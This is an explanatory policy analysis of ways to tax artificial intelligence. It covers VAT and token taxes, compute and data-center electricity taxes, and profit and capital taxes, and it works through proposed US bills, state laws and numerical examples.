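A VAT avoids the build-up by giving each company credit for the tax it has already paid on its purchases. The tutor company charges the test-preparation service $6 in VAT, subtracts the $3 on its own invoice for tokens, and sends the government the difference. The families pay $309, and the government collects $9 in total, exactly 3% of the $300 price. Companies need their suppliers' invoices to claim the credit, and the tax office can use those invoices to check what the suppliers report. A 3% retail sales tax would also raise $9,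 but all of it would come from the final sale, so the government would lose the whole amount if the seller hid that sale.

Another advantage of a VAT on all goods is that it raises the same revenue when AI replaces workers, as long as customers buy as much as before. If the shop replaces its clerk with $4,920 worth of tokens a year, a 10% VAT lets it claim an extra $492 in credits, but the AI company has charged the shop that same $492 in VAT. The VAT on the shop's finished goods doesn't change. By contrast, the government loses the $6,120 in payroll tax it collected on the clerk's wage.

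### Taxes that already apply to AI

About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government, and many already apply it to digital services. Britain's standard rate is 20%, nearly seven times the rate Amodei suggested, so VAT adds £2 to a £10 AI subscription. Most British companies can claim the VAT back, but banks and insurers mostly can't, because much of what they sell is exempt from VAT and businesses can't reclaim VAT on what they buy to make exempt sales. A British bank that replaces staff with AI can therefore pay a substantial tax on the AI, even though VAT isn't aimed at automation.

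Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries with a VAT should extend it to the digital services it doesn't yet cover instead of creating a separate AI tax. A country like Britain would then have little to change in how it taxes ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

U.S. states and cities tax digital services very differently. Chicago applies its tax on leased property to software that customers use over the internet, and raised the rate from 9% to 11% in 2025 and to 15% in 2026. Maryland began charging 3% on data and information technology services in July 2025. Both taxes are broad enough to cover many AI services, and both apply to business customers. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, taxing business customers is a mistake, because a software company in Maryland can pay tax on the services it uses and then have to charge tax on what it sells.

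More such taxes may follow. *States introduce AI tax changes* (Cohn 2026) reports that some state lawmakers have introduced tax bills aimed at the growing use of AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, including a VAT and taxes on cloud computing, digital goods and AI revenue. Ramzanali notes that some cities would need their state's permission to adopt the taxes on his list.

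### A VAT or a new AI tax

Muresianu thinks the United States, the only developed country without a VAT, should adopt one whatever happens with AI. He argues that consumption taxes are steadier than income taxes and do less economic damage. He opposes special taxes on AI, and compares them to taxing railroads in the late 19th century or inventory software in the 1980s. He also expects AI to reduce government deficits if it makes the economy more productive, because higher incomes bring in more tax.

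Muresianu groups Korinek and Lockwood with the people who want special AI taxes, but they agree with him on much. In their working paper, they oppose taxes on robots and computing power as a main source of revenue in the first stage, and they suggest collecting a token tax through an existing VAT or sales tax. Their main disagreement with him is over whether AI could overturn the principles of public finance. Muresianu calls that scenario "science fiction", while Korinek and Lockwood want governments to start preparing for it.

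Muresianu would use the VAT both to reduce the deficit and to replace part of the income tax. Each dollar can go to only one of those uses, and neither provides money for displaced workers. Paying for a jobs program like Casar's would require a larger VAT or a smaller income tax cut.

A VAT would also be hard to pass in the United States, where Bloomberg Government expects an additional consumption tax to be politically unpopular. Taxes on AI companies are more popular. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. The two kinds of tax may differ less than their popularity suggests, since AI companies could pass a tax on to their customers.

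On September 24, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. His office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes the bill as a way to make the companies that benefit most from AI invest in American workers. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), it would create three taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI use, and one on the "excess profits" of AI companies. The money would go into a fund for job programs, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits, which would replace at least 75% of a worker's wage for 26 weeks. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The bill had no cosponsors at introduction, and Kelly's office didn't immediately tell Roll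 Call how much the taxes would raise.

The bill taxes AI use per unit of "computational processing", which, as the tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out, it defines as 10 kilobytes of binary data. This avoids the problem of different tokenizers, because a kilobyte is the same for every model. But 10 kilobytes of plain English text is about 2,500 tokens, so a one-megabyte AI-generated picture would count as 100 units, the same as 250,000 tokens of text, or roughly 190,000 words. That much text costs $10 from GPT-6.2 Astra, and a picture usually costs far less. If the law measures the finished file, the company could also lower its tax by saving the picture in a more compact format.

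By Korinek and Lockwood's standards, the excess-profits tax is the best of the three. They favor taxing returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, because the company would still invest. The advertising tax falls on something businesses buy to sell their products, so it has the same fault as a tax on business AI.

### How much would be left to tax

Exempting businesses could remove most of the base of an AI tax. The exact split of AI sales between businesses and consumers is uncertain and varies a lot between companies, since some sell mainly to programmers and employers and others sell millions of personal subscriptions. If businesses account for half of all AI sales, a tax on consumers alone has to be 6% to raise as much as a 3% tax on everyone. If they account for 80%, it has to be 15%, and at 90% it has to be 30%. These rates don't account for consumers buying less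 in response to the tax.

The problem would get worse if more employers replaced workers with AI, which is the scenario that worries supporters of a token tax. Those employers' AI purchases are business purchases, so the tax would reach a smaller share of AI sales.

A general VAT doesn't have this weakness. The shop gets a credit for the tax on its tokens, but its customers pay VAT on the full price of its goods, which includes the cost of the tokens. If Congress taxed only AI and exempted the shop, nobody would pay tax on those tokens. This makes the business exemption much harder to defend in a tax on AI alone than in a general VAT.

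### Telling the buyers apart

Korinek and Lockwood say that a token tax should apply to consumer chatbots but not to AI that companies use in manufacturing or research. This distinction is easy to apply to a car factory and a teenager, because they buy different products. It is harder to apply when one subscription serves both work and personal use. A freelance translator may use hers to check translations and plan a vacation, and an employee may write personal letters on an account that his employer pays for.

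Under a VAT, the AI company doesn't have to know whether a subscription is for business or personal use. It can charge everyone the tax and leave registered businesses to claim it back. The translator has to work out how much of her subscription is for business, and the tax office can check her claim. The method is imperfect because many countries let very small businesses stay out of the VAT system, and those businesses can't claim anything back.

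A separate AI tax without credits would have to exempt business purchases. AI companies could ask for a certificate, as American stores do when a customer is buying goods to resell, or they could charge the tax on personal subscriptions and exempt business plans and tokens sold to programmers. The second method is simpler, but anyone can sign up as a programmer and use the tokens for personal letters. At 3%, few people would bother to avoid 60 cents a month on a $20 subscription. At 30%, they would save $6 a month, and an app would soon make avoidance easy. Exempting businesses leaves a small base, which needs a higher rate to raise the same revenue, and the higher rate would lead more people to buy through the exemption and shrink the base further.

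### Whether the tax is regressive

Bray told Bloomberg Government that a new AI tax would be regressive, meaning it would take a larger share of poorer people's income, because companies would pass it on to consumers. If two people each pay $20 a month for AI, a 10% tax costs each of them $24 a year, which is 0.08% of a $30,000 income but 0.012% of a $200,000 income. Users of free versions would owe nothing under a percentage tax, which helps the poorest. A per-unit tax, however, might lead AI companies to tighten the limits on free use.

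A consumption tax can charge different people different rates. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing a person's income minus her net savings, with higher rates for people who spend more. Someone who earned $500,000 and saved $300,000 would pay tax on $200,000. But an AI company can't calculate such a tax because it doesn't know its customers' incomes or savings, so people would have to report those on an annual return, as they do with income tax. Lockwood also told Bloomberg Government that exceptions for certain income brackets could make consumption taxes progressive, though he admitted that they had little chance politically.

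How the government spends the money may matter more than how it collects it. Suppose one person spends $20,000 a year, another spends $200,000, and both pay a 10% consumption tax. The first pays $2,000 and the second pays $20,000. If the government divides the money equally, each gets $11,000, so the first person comes out $9,000 ahead even though both paid the same rate. In a model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a consumption tax reduces inequality if it pays for a basic income, but increases inequality if it pays for capital investment or AI subsidies. Casar and Kelly would both spend the revenue from their taxes on workers and people looking for work, which is much closer to a basic income than to the other two uses.

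## The case for taxing compute

Unlike the taxes described so far, which apply to what AI companies sell, a compute tax applies to what they need to produce it, which could mean chips, data centers, electricity or the calculations themselves. The best argument for it is that most of these are hard to hide. A company can produce an extra million tokens without anyone outside noticing, but a 100-megawatt data center running at full power uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes.

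A compute tax would also have few large taxpayers to track. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) projects that "hyperscalers", the companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run the largest data centers, will spend roughly $700 billion on them this year. Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that utilities already record each site's electricity and water use, but that it is much harder to work out how much of that use went to AI.

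| Tax on | Who pays | Who can check | Separates AI from other computing? | Separates training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Importer, seller or buyer | Customs officers, auditors | Partly, if the law lists AI chips | No |
| Data center receipts | Data center operator | Auditors, using customers' invoices | Only roughly, by exempting some sites | No |
| Electricity | Whoever pays the power bill or runs the generator | The utility | No | No |
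| FLOPs | AI company or cloud provider | Cloud provider, from its logs | Partly | Yes, if the logs are accurate |

### Chips and calculations

A chip tax would be the easiest to collect, because a handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the chips cross a border before anyone uses them. But the buyer would pay the same one-time tax whether the chip runs constantly or sits unused. The tax would also miss chips already installed.

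Ramzanali lists tariffs and export fees among the ways to tax AI chips. The United States has tried versions of each, though neither was designed to replace taxes on wages. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, the Trump administration put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those meant for American data centers, the chips that a tax on domestic AI would need to cover.

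A FLOP is one basic step of arithmetic, and a tax on FLOPs comes closest to taxing computing itself. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOPs per token for each of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to process a million tokens. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per training token, so training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

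Suppose the government sets the rate so that the tax on a million tokens of inference is 10 cents. The company would then owe $4.5 million for training the model before it had sold anything, and would still owe it if the model failed. That may be why Irwin and colleagues rate a FLOP tax as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low risk, while rating both as easy to audit.

A law could tax inference only. According to Irwin and colleagues, cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. A tax office could ask for those records, but a company that trains models on its own machines would have to report its own use. The law would also have to define an operation, since a chip can do more calculations per second when it uses less precise numbers. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a compute tax with a token tax,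 though they think tokens track the value of AI's work better than FLOPs do.

### Taxing electricity

Virginia's data center electricity tax, the first in the country, took effect on July 1, 2026. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years. When several companies share a site, the one responsible for the utility account owes the tax, which the utility lists separately on the bill. Sites that generate their own power report their use to one state agency, which checks it with another. This is about as simple as a new tax gets, except that the tax on self-generated power depends on the operator's own report.

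Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches that cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If the state's data centers used 80 billion, they would pay $880 million and get about $280 million back, so the effective rate would fall to 0.75 cents. Above the cap, the state's revenue can't grow with AI, although that growth was one of the main reasons for taxing AI.

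Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment, which costs the state roughly three times as much as the capped electricity tax can raise, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The post describes the compromise as essentially what industry lobbyists asked for.

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a similar federal tax in the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102). Data centers with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt would pay 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity they use, with no tax-free allowance. A site just above that threshold would owe about $87,600 a year if it ran continuously, while one just below it would owe nothing. Techstrong IT puts the tax on a 1-gigawatt site at $87.6 million a year at full capacity.

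The bill doesn't require that a facility be used for AI. It covers any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information, so a data center that runs a bank's payment system or a video service would count. It also taxes "each data center" without specifying whether the owner, the operator or the tenants owe the tax. Virginia's law is much clearer on this point.

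In *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), the Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year "based on current data center electricity use nationwide." At a cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used the same amount in 2023, so the electricity figure is probably three years old.

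The national total also looks too low given Virginia's revenue forecast. The Virginia General Assembly expects its tax to raise the full $600 million each year, which requires at least 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Virginia would then account for 31% of the supposed national total, a lot even for the world's largest data center market. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supports taxing data centers, cites the same laboratory report's prediction that data centers' electricity demand could double or triple by 2028. If so, the Salinas tax would raise about $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year.

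Even $5.3 billion is small compared with the roughly $4 trillion a year that the federal government collects from labor. Raising $100 billion from 176 billion kilowatt-hours would require a tax of 57 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what the electricity costs. If operators used three times as much electricity, the rate would still have to be 19 cents, which would give them a strong reason to use less.

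Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants taxes on AI to help pay for universal health care, free education, guaranteed jobs and better unemployment insurance. In *Warren for TIME* (2026) she proposes "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" as a first step, alongside a wealth tax and higher corporate taxes. She gives no rate, but she writes that bigger data centers should pay more, which could mean a higher rate for them or a flat rate on more electricity. If the rate were one that most people would call reasonable, the other taxes would have to raise nearly all the money for her program.

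An electricity tax suits Mark Cuban's aim of saving energy better than his own tax on the number of tokens, because it rewards caching. But the incentive is weak. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and makes up a tenth of the $9.84 that the shop pays for a million tokens. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour then adds about 10 cents to that price, while a 3% tax on AI sales adds about 30 cents.

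### Taxing data center receipts

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax what data center operators receive from their customers. A white paper that his staff published in August proposes a "low single-digit rate." In October he released draft legislation to help pay for assistance to workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The draft would also remove several tax breaks for data centers.

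The white paper would separate AI from other computing only indirectly. It would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers. For all but the largest companies, it would also reduce the tax in proportion to the value of equipment from before 2024, using age as a rough stand-in for AI. A data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax. This method will work less well each year as companies replace their old servers, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

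Defining AI data centers directly in law would also be difficult. In July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would slow tax deductions for AI data centers and make operators report their electricity and water use. Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if at least 20% of its use is for AI, but Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) note in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate that share. For their Tax Foundation revenue estimates, they had to assume that anywhere from 35% to 70% of otherwise eligible data centers would pass the test.

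Receipts are easy to check when one company rents computing from another, since both have the invoice. But there is no invoice when Google runs its own model in its own data center. Wyden's staff would handle this with "deemed minimum gross receipts", an estimate of the data center's costs plus a normal profit. The operator would pay tax on the estimate or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

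Suppose a company's data center costs $800 million a year, counting electricity, wages and a share of the buildings and equipment. With a 15% markup, its deemed receipts are $920 million, and a 3% tax on them is $27.6 million. Taxing deemed receipts removes much of the advantage that a tax on every sale gives to companies that do everything themselves. But a data center that loses money also owes the tax, as if it had made a profit.

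The white paper suggests applying the estimate only to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets and to sites that sell over half their services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centers. A customer that large could try to avoid the second rule by buying just under half of the services at each of several sites, although the staff also want rules for companies that control a data center through loans or guarantees.

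Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to taxing receipts at all. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (2026), he considers a model data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, or 20% of its $33 million pre-tax profit. The share of profit taken equals the tax rate divided by the margin, so at a 10% margin it would be 30%. Existing taxes on the model site take between 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California, where the new tax would bring the total to 100%.

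The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the operator pays the whole tax out of its profit. If every American operator owes 3%, they can probably pass some of it on to customers, because demand for AI computing is so high. Michel argues more convincingly that the tax hits the least profitable operators hardest, though it is meant for the hyperscalers.

### Taxing steel in the industrial revolution

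Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during industrialization. Steel went into rails, machines, ships and buildings, so a tax on it would have made almost everything that raised living standards more expensive. Businesses likewise use computing power to produce other things. Korinek and Lockwood advise exempting business purchases, which is at least possible with a tax on AI sales but nearly impossible with a compute tax, because the same chip may help a drug company with research one minute and a teenager with homework the next.

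Supporters can answer that the proposed rates are low. A tax of 1% or 2% on steel would not have stopped the industrial revolution. This is a reasonable defense of the bills in Congress, but only because they raise so little. The objection would still apply to a compute tax large enough to replace a substantial part of the revenue from taxing wages.

The stronger argument for taxing compute is that production can harm bystanders, as steel mills did when they filled their neighbors' air with smoke. The theorem behind the advice to exempt businesses assumes there is no such harm. When there is, a tax that matches it, called a Pigouvian tax, can make the economy more efficient because companies start to take that harm into account. The case for a compute tax therefore depends a good deal on how much data centers harm the people around them and on whether the tax matches that harm.

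### Would data centers move abroad?

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." Michel warns that Wyden's tax could end new data center development and the United States' lead in AI. Lautz and colleagues also think the tax could drive investment overseas, since it doesn't apply to data centers in other countries. Faivre and Cen, who are much more sympathetic to taxing AI, list offshoring as a risk of taxing electricity or water.

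None of them estimates how many data centers would move. The closest figure is Lautz and colleagues' estimate that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run, but that bill changes deductions rather than taxing receipts or power. Leddy also quotes a warning from Scott Lincicome of Cato that the business will go overseas, but Lincicome was writing about blocking data centers, not taxing them. Lincicome predicts that companies will build them in the United States even without subsidies.

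There is better evidence that taxes affect where companies build within the country. Market analysts at DC Byte say in *What New Taxes Mean for Virginia's Data Center Market* (2026) that favorable taxes have been an important contributor to Virginia's lead since 2010. But moving from Virginia to Ohio is much easier than moving to another country, and a company that moved to Ohio would still owe a federal tax.

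The tax would also be small. The $1.76 billion Salinas expects it to raise is about a quarter of one percent of what hyperscalers are spending on data centers this year. Electricity prices already differ by more than a cent between many states and countries, and builders also care about how soon they can get power. Local opposition can matter more than any of these factors. TaxProf Blog reports that a company owned by the investment firm Blackstone gave up its part of a 2,100-acre project in Virginia after residents organized against it and a zoning lawsuit exposed a procedural defect.

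A large tax would be more likely to drive computing abroad, especially training, which can be done almost anywhere because no customer is waiting for an answer. A tariff on chips for American data centers would give companies the clearest reason to leave. Most advanced AI chips are made in Asia, and a company could avoid the tariff by installing them in Canada or the Gulf and selling the results to Americans.

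Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers. They suggest that America's lead and barriers other than tax may keep companies from leaving. They have decided that data centers in space would owe the tax on any services sold to Americans.

### Paying for power and water

Some supporters would tax data centers even if AI never took anyone's job, because of the harm they do to their neighbors. A utility has to build power lines and plants for the demand it expects. If a data center then uses less power than planned, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from other customers, so a family's bill can rise even when the family uses no more electricity. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Some communities near data centers have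 also reported interruptions to their water supply.

The general effect of data centers on power prices is less clear. Warren writes that electricity costs have risen by as much as 267% in five years for families near large data centers, but that is the worst case. Independent Women's *Why We Don't Need to Tax AI* (2026) cites an Institute for Energy Research study that found average prices were almost the same in the ten states with the most data centers as in the others. But a statewide average can hide a big increase in one county, and companies may choose states where power was already cheap.

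If the problem is the cost of the grid, the most direct solution is to change what data centers pay for power. Ohio makes large data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. A bipartisan House bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would require states to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new plants and lines they need, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. In September, a Senate Democrat blocked a House-passed bill on data centers' energy costs because he thought it didn't go far enough, CBS News reported.

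A flat tax on electricity is a poor substitute for such rules. Techstrong IT points out that two 500-megawatt sites can impose very different costs on the grid, depending on where they are and when they use power, yet they would owe the same tax for the same electricity. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxing reserved capacity instead would encourage companies to make their demand more predictable. Virginia and Salinas also don't tax water, although electricity use doesn't measure the damage a data center does if it drains a town's supply.

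The money may not reach people who live near data centers either. Revenue from Virginia's tax goes into the state's general budget. Salinas would divide hers equally among federal funds for conservation, affordable housing, toxic waste cleanup, highways and energy loan guarantees, none of which is designed to lower those residents' power bills. Public Citizen would help more directly by spending some of the revenue from an electricity tax on cutting power bills for low- and moderate-income households. It would also adjust the tax for operators that bring local residential rates down by at least 1%.

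## The case for taxing profits and capital

A tax on tokens or electricity takes the same amount from a company that makes a large profit with AI as from one that loses money on it. The shop that replaced its clerk saves $40,000 in wages and $3,060 in employer payroll tax and spends $4,920 on tokens, so its profit rises by about $38,000 a year. A 3% tax on the tokens raises $148, while the ordinary 21% federal corporate tax on the extra profit raises about $8,000. That is more than the $6,120 in payroll taxes that the Treasury lost, though it also lost the clerk's income tax.

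This is the main argument for taxing the gains from AI wherever they appear, rather than taxing its use. Nobody has to define a token or an AI data center, because the tax applies to profit from any source. The shop's gain may not last, though. If its competitors also replace their clerks and they all cut prices, the customers get the benefit and there is no extra profit to tax.

People who take this view want different things from Congress. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* for higher taxes on income from capital in general, such as profits, dividends and gains on shares. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants the public to own half of the biggest AI companies. Douglas Holtz-Eakin and the Tax Foundation see no need for a tax aimed at AI.

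### Taxing profit without discouraging investment

Investors fund a project only if they expect to earn at least what they could get elsewhere at similar risk. Economists call that minimum the normal return, and anything above it economic rent. An AI company might earn rent because it has the best model, or because it bought chips before they became scarce.

Suppose the normal return is 8%, and a company is thinking of building two data centers for $1 billion each. Each has to earn at least $80 million a year after tax and wear and tear, or the company won't build it.

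| | Data center A | Data center B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $200 million | $90 million |
| Left after a 30% tax on all profit | $140 million | $63 million |
| Left after a 30% tax on rent | $164 million | $87 million |
| Left after an 80% tax on rent | $104 million | $82 million |

With a 30% tax on all profit, the company doesn't build B. With a rent tax, which applies only to profit above $80 million, it builds both, even if the rate is 80%. At a 30% rate, the exemption lowers revenue from $60 million, all from A, to $39 million from the two together. The rent tax would need a rate of about 46% to raise $60 million, but the country would have both data centers.

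Risk makes rent much harder to measure. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million on training a model. Nine fail, and the tenth takes in $1.5 billion. A 50% tax on the winner's $1.4 billion profit takes $700 million, which leaves the ten companies' investors with $800 million of the $1 billion they put in. Investors who expected that wouldn't fund any of them. If the government also refunds half of each loser's $100 million, it still collects a net $250 million, and the investors end up with $1.25 billion. But US law generally lets a company use losses only to reduce its tax on later profits, which doesn't help a company that has closed.

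Gordon and Patel agree that a tax on a true windfall does not reduce the investment that produced it. They doubt that today's tax system could capture much of such a windfall, and they think the revenue may be years away.

A government can also exempt the normal return by letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once, as US law now does. At a 21% rate, deducting $1 billion of servers saves a profitable company $210 million. In effect, the Treasury pays 21% of the cost and then takes 21% of the profit. If the servers earn a normal return of 8%, the Treasury gets $16.8 million a year, which is 8% of its $210 million. If they earn 20%, it gets $42 million, and the extra $25.2 million is a tax on rent.

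If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the tax code subsidizes the investment. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* warns that this encourages companies to build AI data centers with debt, which raises financial risks. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) propose sharply limiting interest deductions. They also suggest making companies deduct the cost of equipment gradually as it wears out, which would restore the tax on the normal return.

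### Gains that nobody taxes

Wamhoff and colleagues at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank, don't recommend a single approach to AI in their brief, but they say Congress should at least fix existing taxes on investors and corporations.

The biggest gap Gordon and Patel describe is in how shares are taxed when they rise in value. If an AI founder's shares go from $1 million to $1 billion, she owes no income tax on the gain until she sells. If she never sells, her heirs can treat the value at her death as their purchase price, a rule known as step-up in basis, and the $999 million gain is never taxed as income. Gordon and Patel's options include ending this rule, raising tax rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and perhaps taxing wealth.

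Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax the very rich every year on gains in publicly traded shares, whether or not they sold. On assets that are harder to value, they would pay when they sold, plus a charge to offset the benefit of delaying the tax. Wamhoff and colleagues admit that such reforms face technical and legal problems, so they want a stronger corporate tax as a backup, since it can tax profits before they reach shareholders who may pay nothing themselves.

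### What AI might do to the national debt

Gordon and Patel write that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope." They rely partly on projections in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper starts from CBO's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP now to 175% in 2056. It then adds four scenarios for AI's effects, assuming that Congress changes nothing.

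| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth of households | 126 |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth of households | About 126 |
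| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 126 |

AI helps the budget in every scenario, but debt still grows faster than the economy. Gordon and Patel say that debt is lowest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the highest earners. The second scenario reaches the same 126% debt ratio without any job losses, so the benefit to the Treasury comes from the concentration of income among people in high tax brackets.

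The last scenario has twice the extra growth of the second and ends with the same debt, because capital income bears less tax. Dynan and colleagues assume a 15% rate on it. For new investments that earn only a normal return, they use 10%, a rough average of CBO's figures for equipment and buildings. For rent and returns on existing assets, they combine the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% tax on capital gains:

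1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.21) ≈ 28%.

They assume that AI's capital income divides equally between these two kinds, which gives 19%, and subtract 4 percentage points for tax evasion. Neither the split nor the evasion figure is a measurement.

If the extra income were instead taxed at 25.9%, the average federal rate for the top fifth of households, debt would end at 81% of GDP, below today's level. Gordon and Patel present this as the result of taxing capital like other income. In the original scenario, well-off workers share the gains with capital owners. The arithmetic is the same, but nobody has modeled how investors would respond to such a large tax increase.

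Even the improvement without new taxes may be smaller than it appears. In the first scenario, debt ends 39 points lower than in CBO's forecast, but 30 of those points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue as a share of GDP. Congress would have to let Social Security benefits fall behind wages and many programs shrink relative to the economy. Congress has usually avoided doing this. A model from Yale's Budget Lab gives a more optimistic result, with debt leveling off as a share of the economy if productivity grows fast and there is no mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

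Dynan and colleagues don't model an AI tax. Gordon and Patel's case against one rests on the conflict between slowing AI down and raising money from it. A rough calculation supports them about the debt. Lowering the debt from 126% of GDP to 81% would take about 1.5% of GDP a year in extra revenue for 30 years, if the interest rate on the debt is close to the economy's growth rate. AI sales would have to average half of GDP for a 3% tax on them to raise that much. But Casar and Weinberg want the money for displaced workers, not for the debt.

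### Anthropic's third quarter

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. A 3% tax on all its sales that quarter would have raised $510 million, while a tax on its operating profit would have raised nothing.

This is the best evidence for Casar's complaint that profits arrive too late. But if Anthropic had been unable to raise its prices, the sales tax would have nearly doubled its loss, to about $1.08 billion.

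Losses don't go on forever, because either the company starts making money or investors stop paying for it. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If it earned 20% on the same revenue, a 21% profit tax would raise $714 million a quarter, well above the $510 million from the sales tax. The two taxes raise the same amount when profit is one-seventh of revenue, or about 14%. (Companies calculate tax by the year, and taxable profit differs from operating profit, so an actual tax bill would look different.)

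The government can also tax the owners without waiting for the company to make a profit. Under a tax like Wyden's, an investor whose publicly traded AI shares rose by $1 billion would owe $238 million at today's top capital gains rate of 23.8%, even if the company had lost money all year. If the shares then crashed, she would have paid tax on a gain that no longer existed, so the law would have to let her claim the loss.

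### Profitable companies that pay little

A profit tax starts to raise more than the 3% sales tax at a 14% margin only if companies actually pay 21%. The largest technology companies paid far less on their 2025 profits, according to ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance*. The last column shows the profit margin at which each company's effective rate would raise as much as the sales tax.

| Company | US profit in 2025 | Effective federal tax rate | Margin needed to match a 3% sales tax |
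|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | 38% |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | 125% |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | 214% |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | 83% |

A profit margin can't exceed 100%, so at the tax rate Amazon or Microsoft pays, the profit tax could never raise as much as the token tax. Quartz reported that Amazon's federal tax bill fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion in a year when its profit rose 45%.

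These rates overstate the Treasury's long-run loss. Microsoft's largest listed tax break is $12 billion from depreciation deductions, and a company that deducts the cost of its servers now can't deduct it again later. Its tax will rise if it stops expanding, but it can keep deferring much of the bill as long as it buys more equipment every year.

Congress has already tried to stop this with the corporate alternative minimum tax, which is meant to keep large companies from paying less than 15% of their adjusted profits. The tax should take back $16 billion of Meta's savings from the 2025 tax law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law*. But companies can subtract their fast write-offs for equipment when they calculate adjusted profits, which is one reason a rate of 1.4% is still possible.

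If these four companies had paid the full 21%, the Treasury would have collected about $69 billion more for the year. To raise that much, a 3% tax on AI sales would need $2.3 trillion of sales. The $69 billion is the strongest figure in favor of fixing the corporate tax first, though the companies will pay part of it later.

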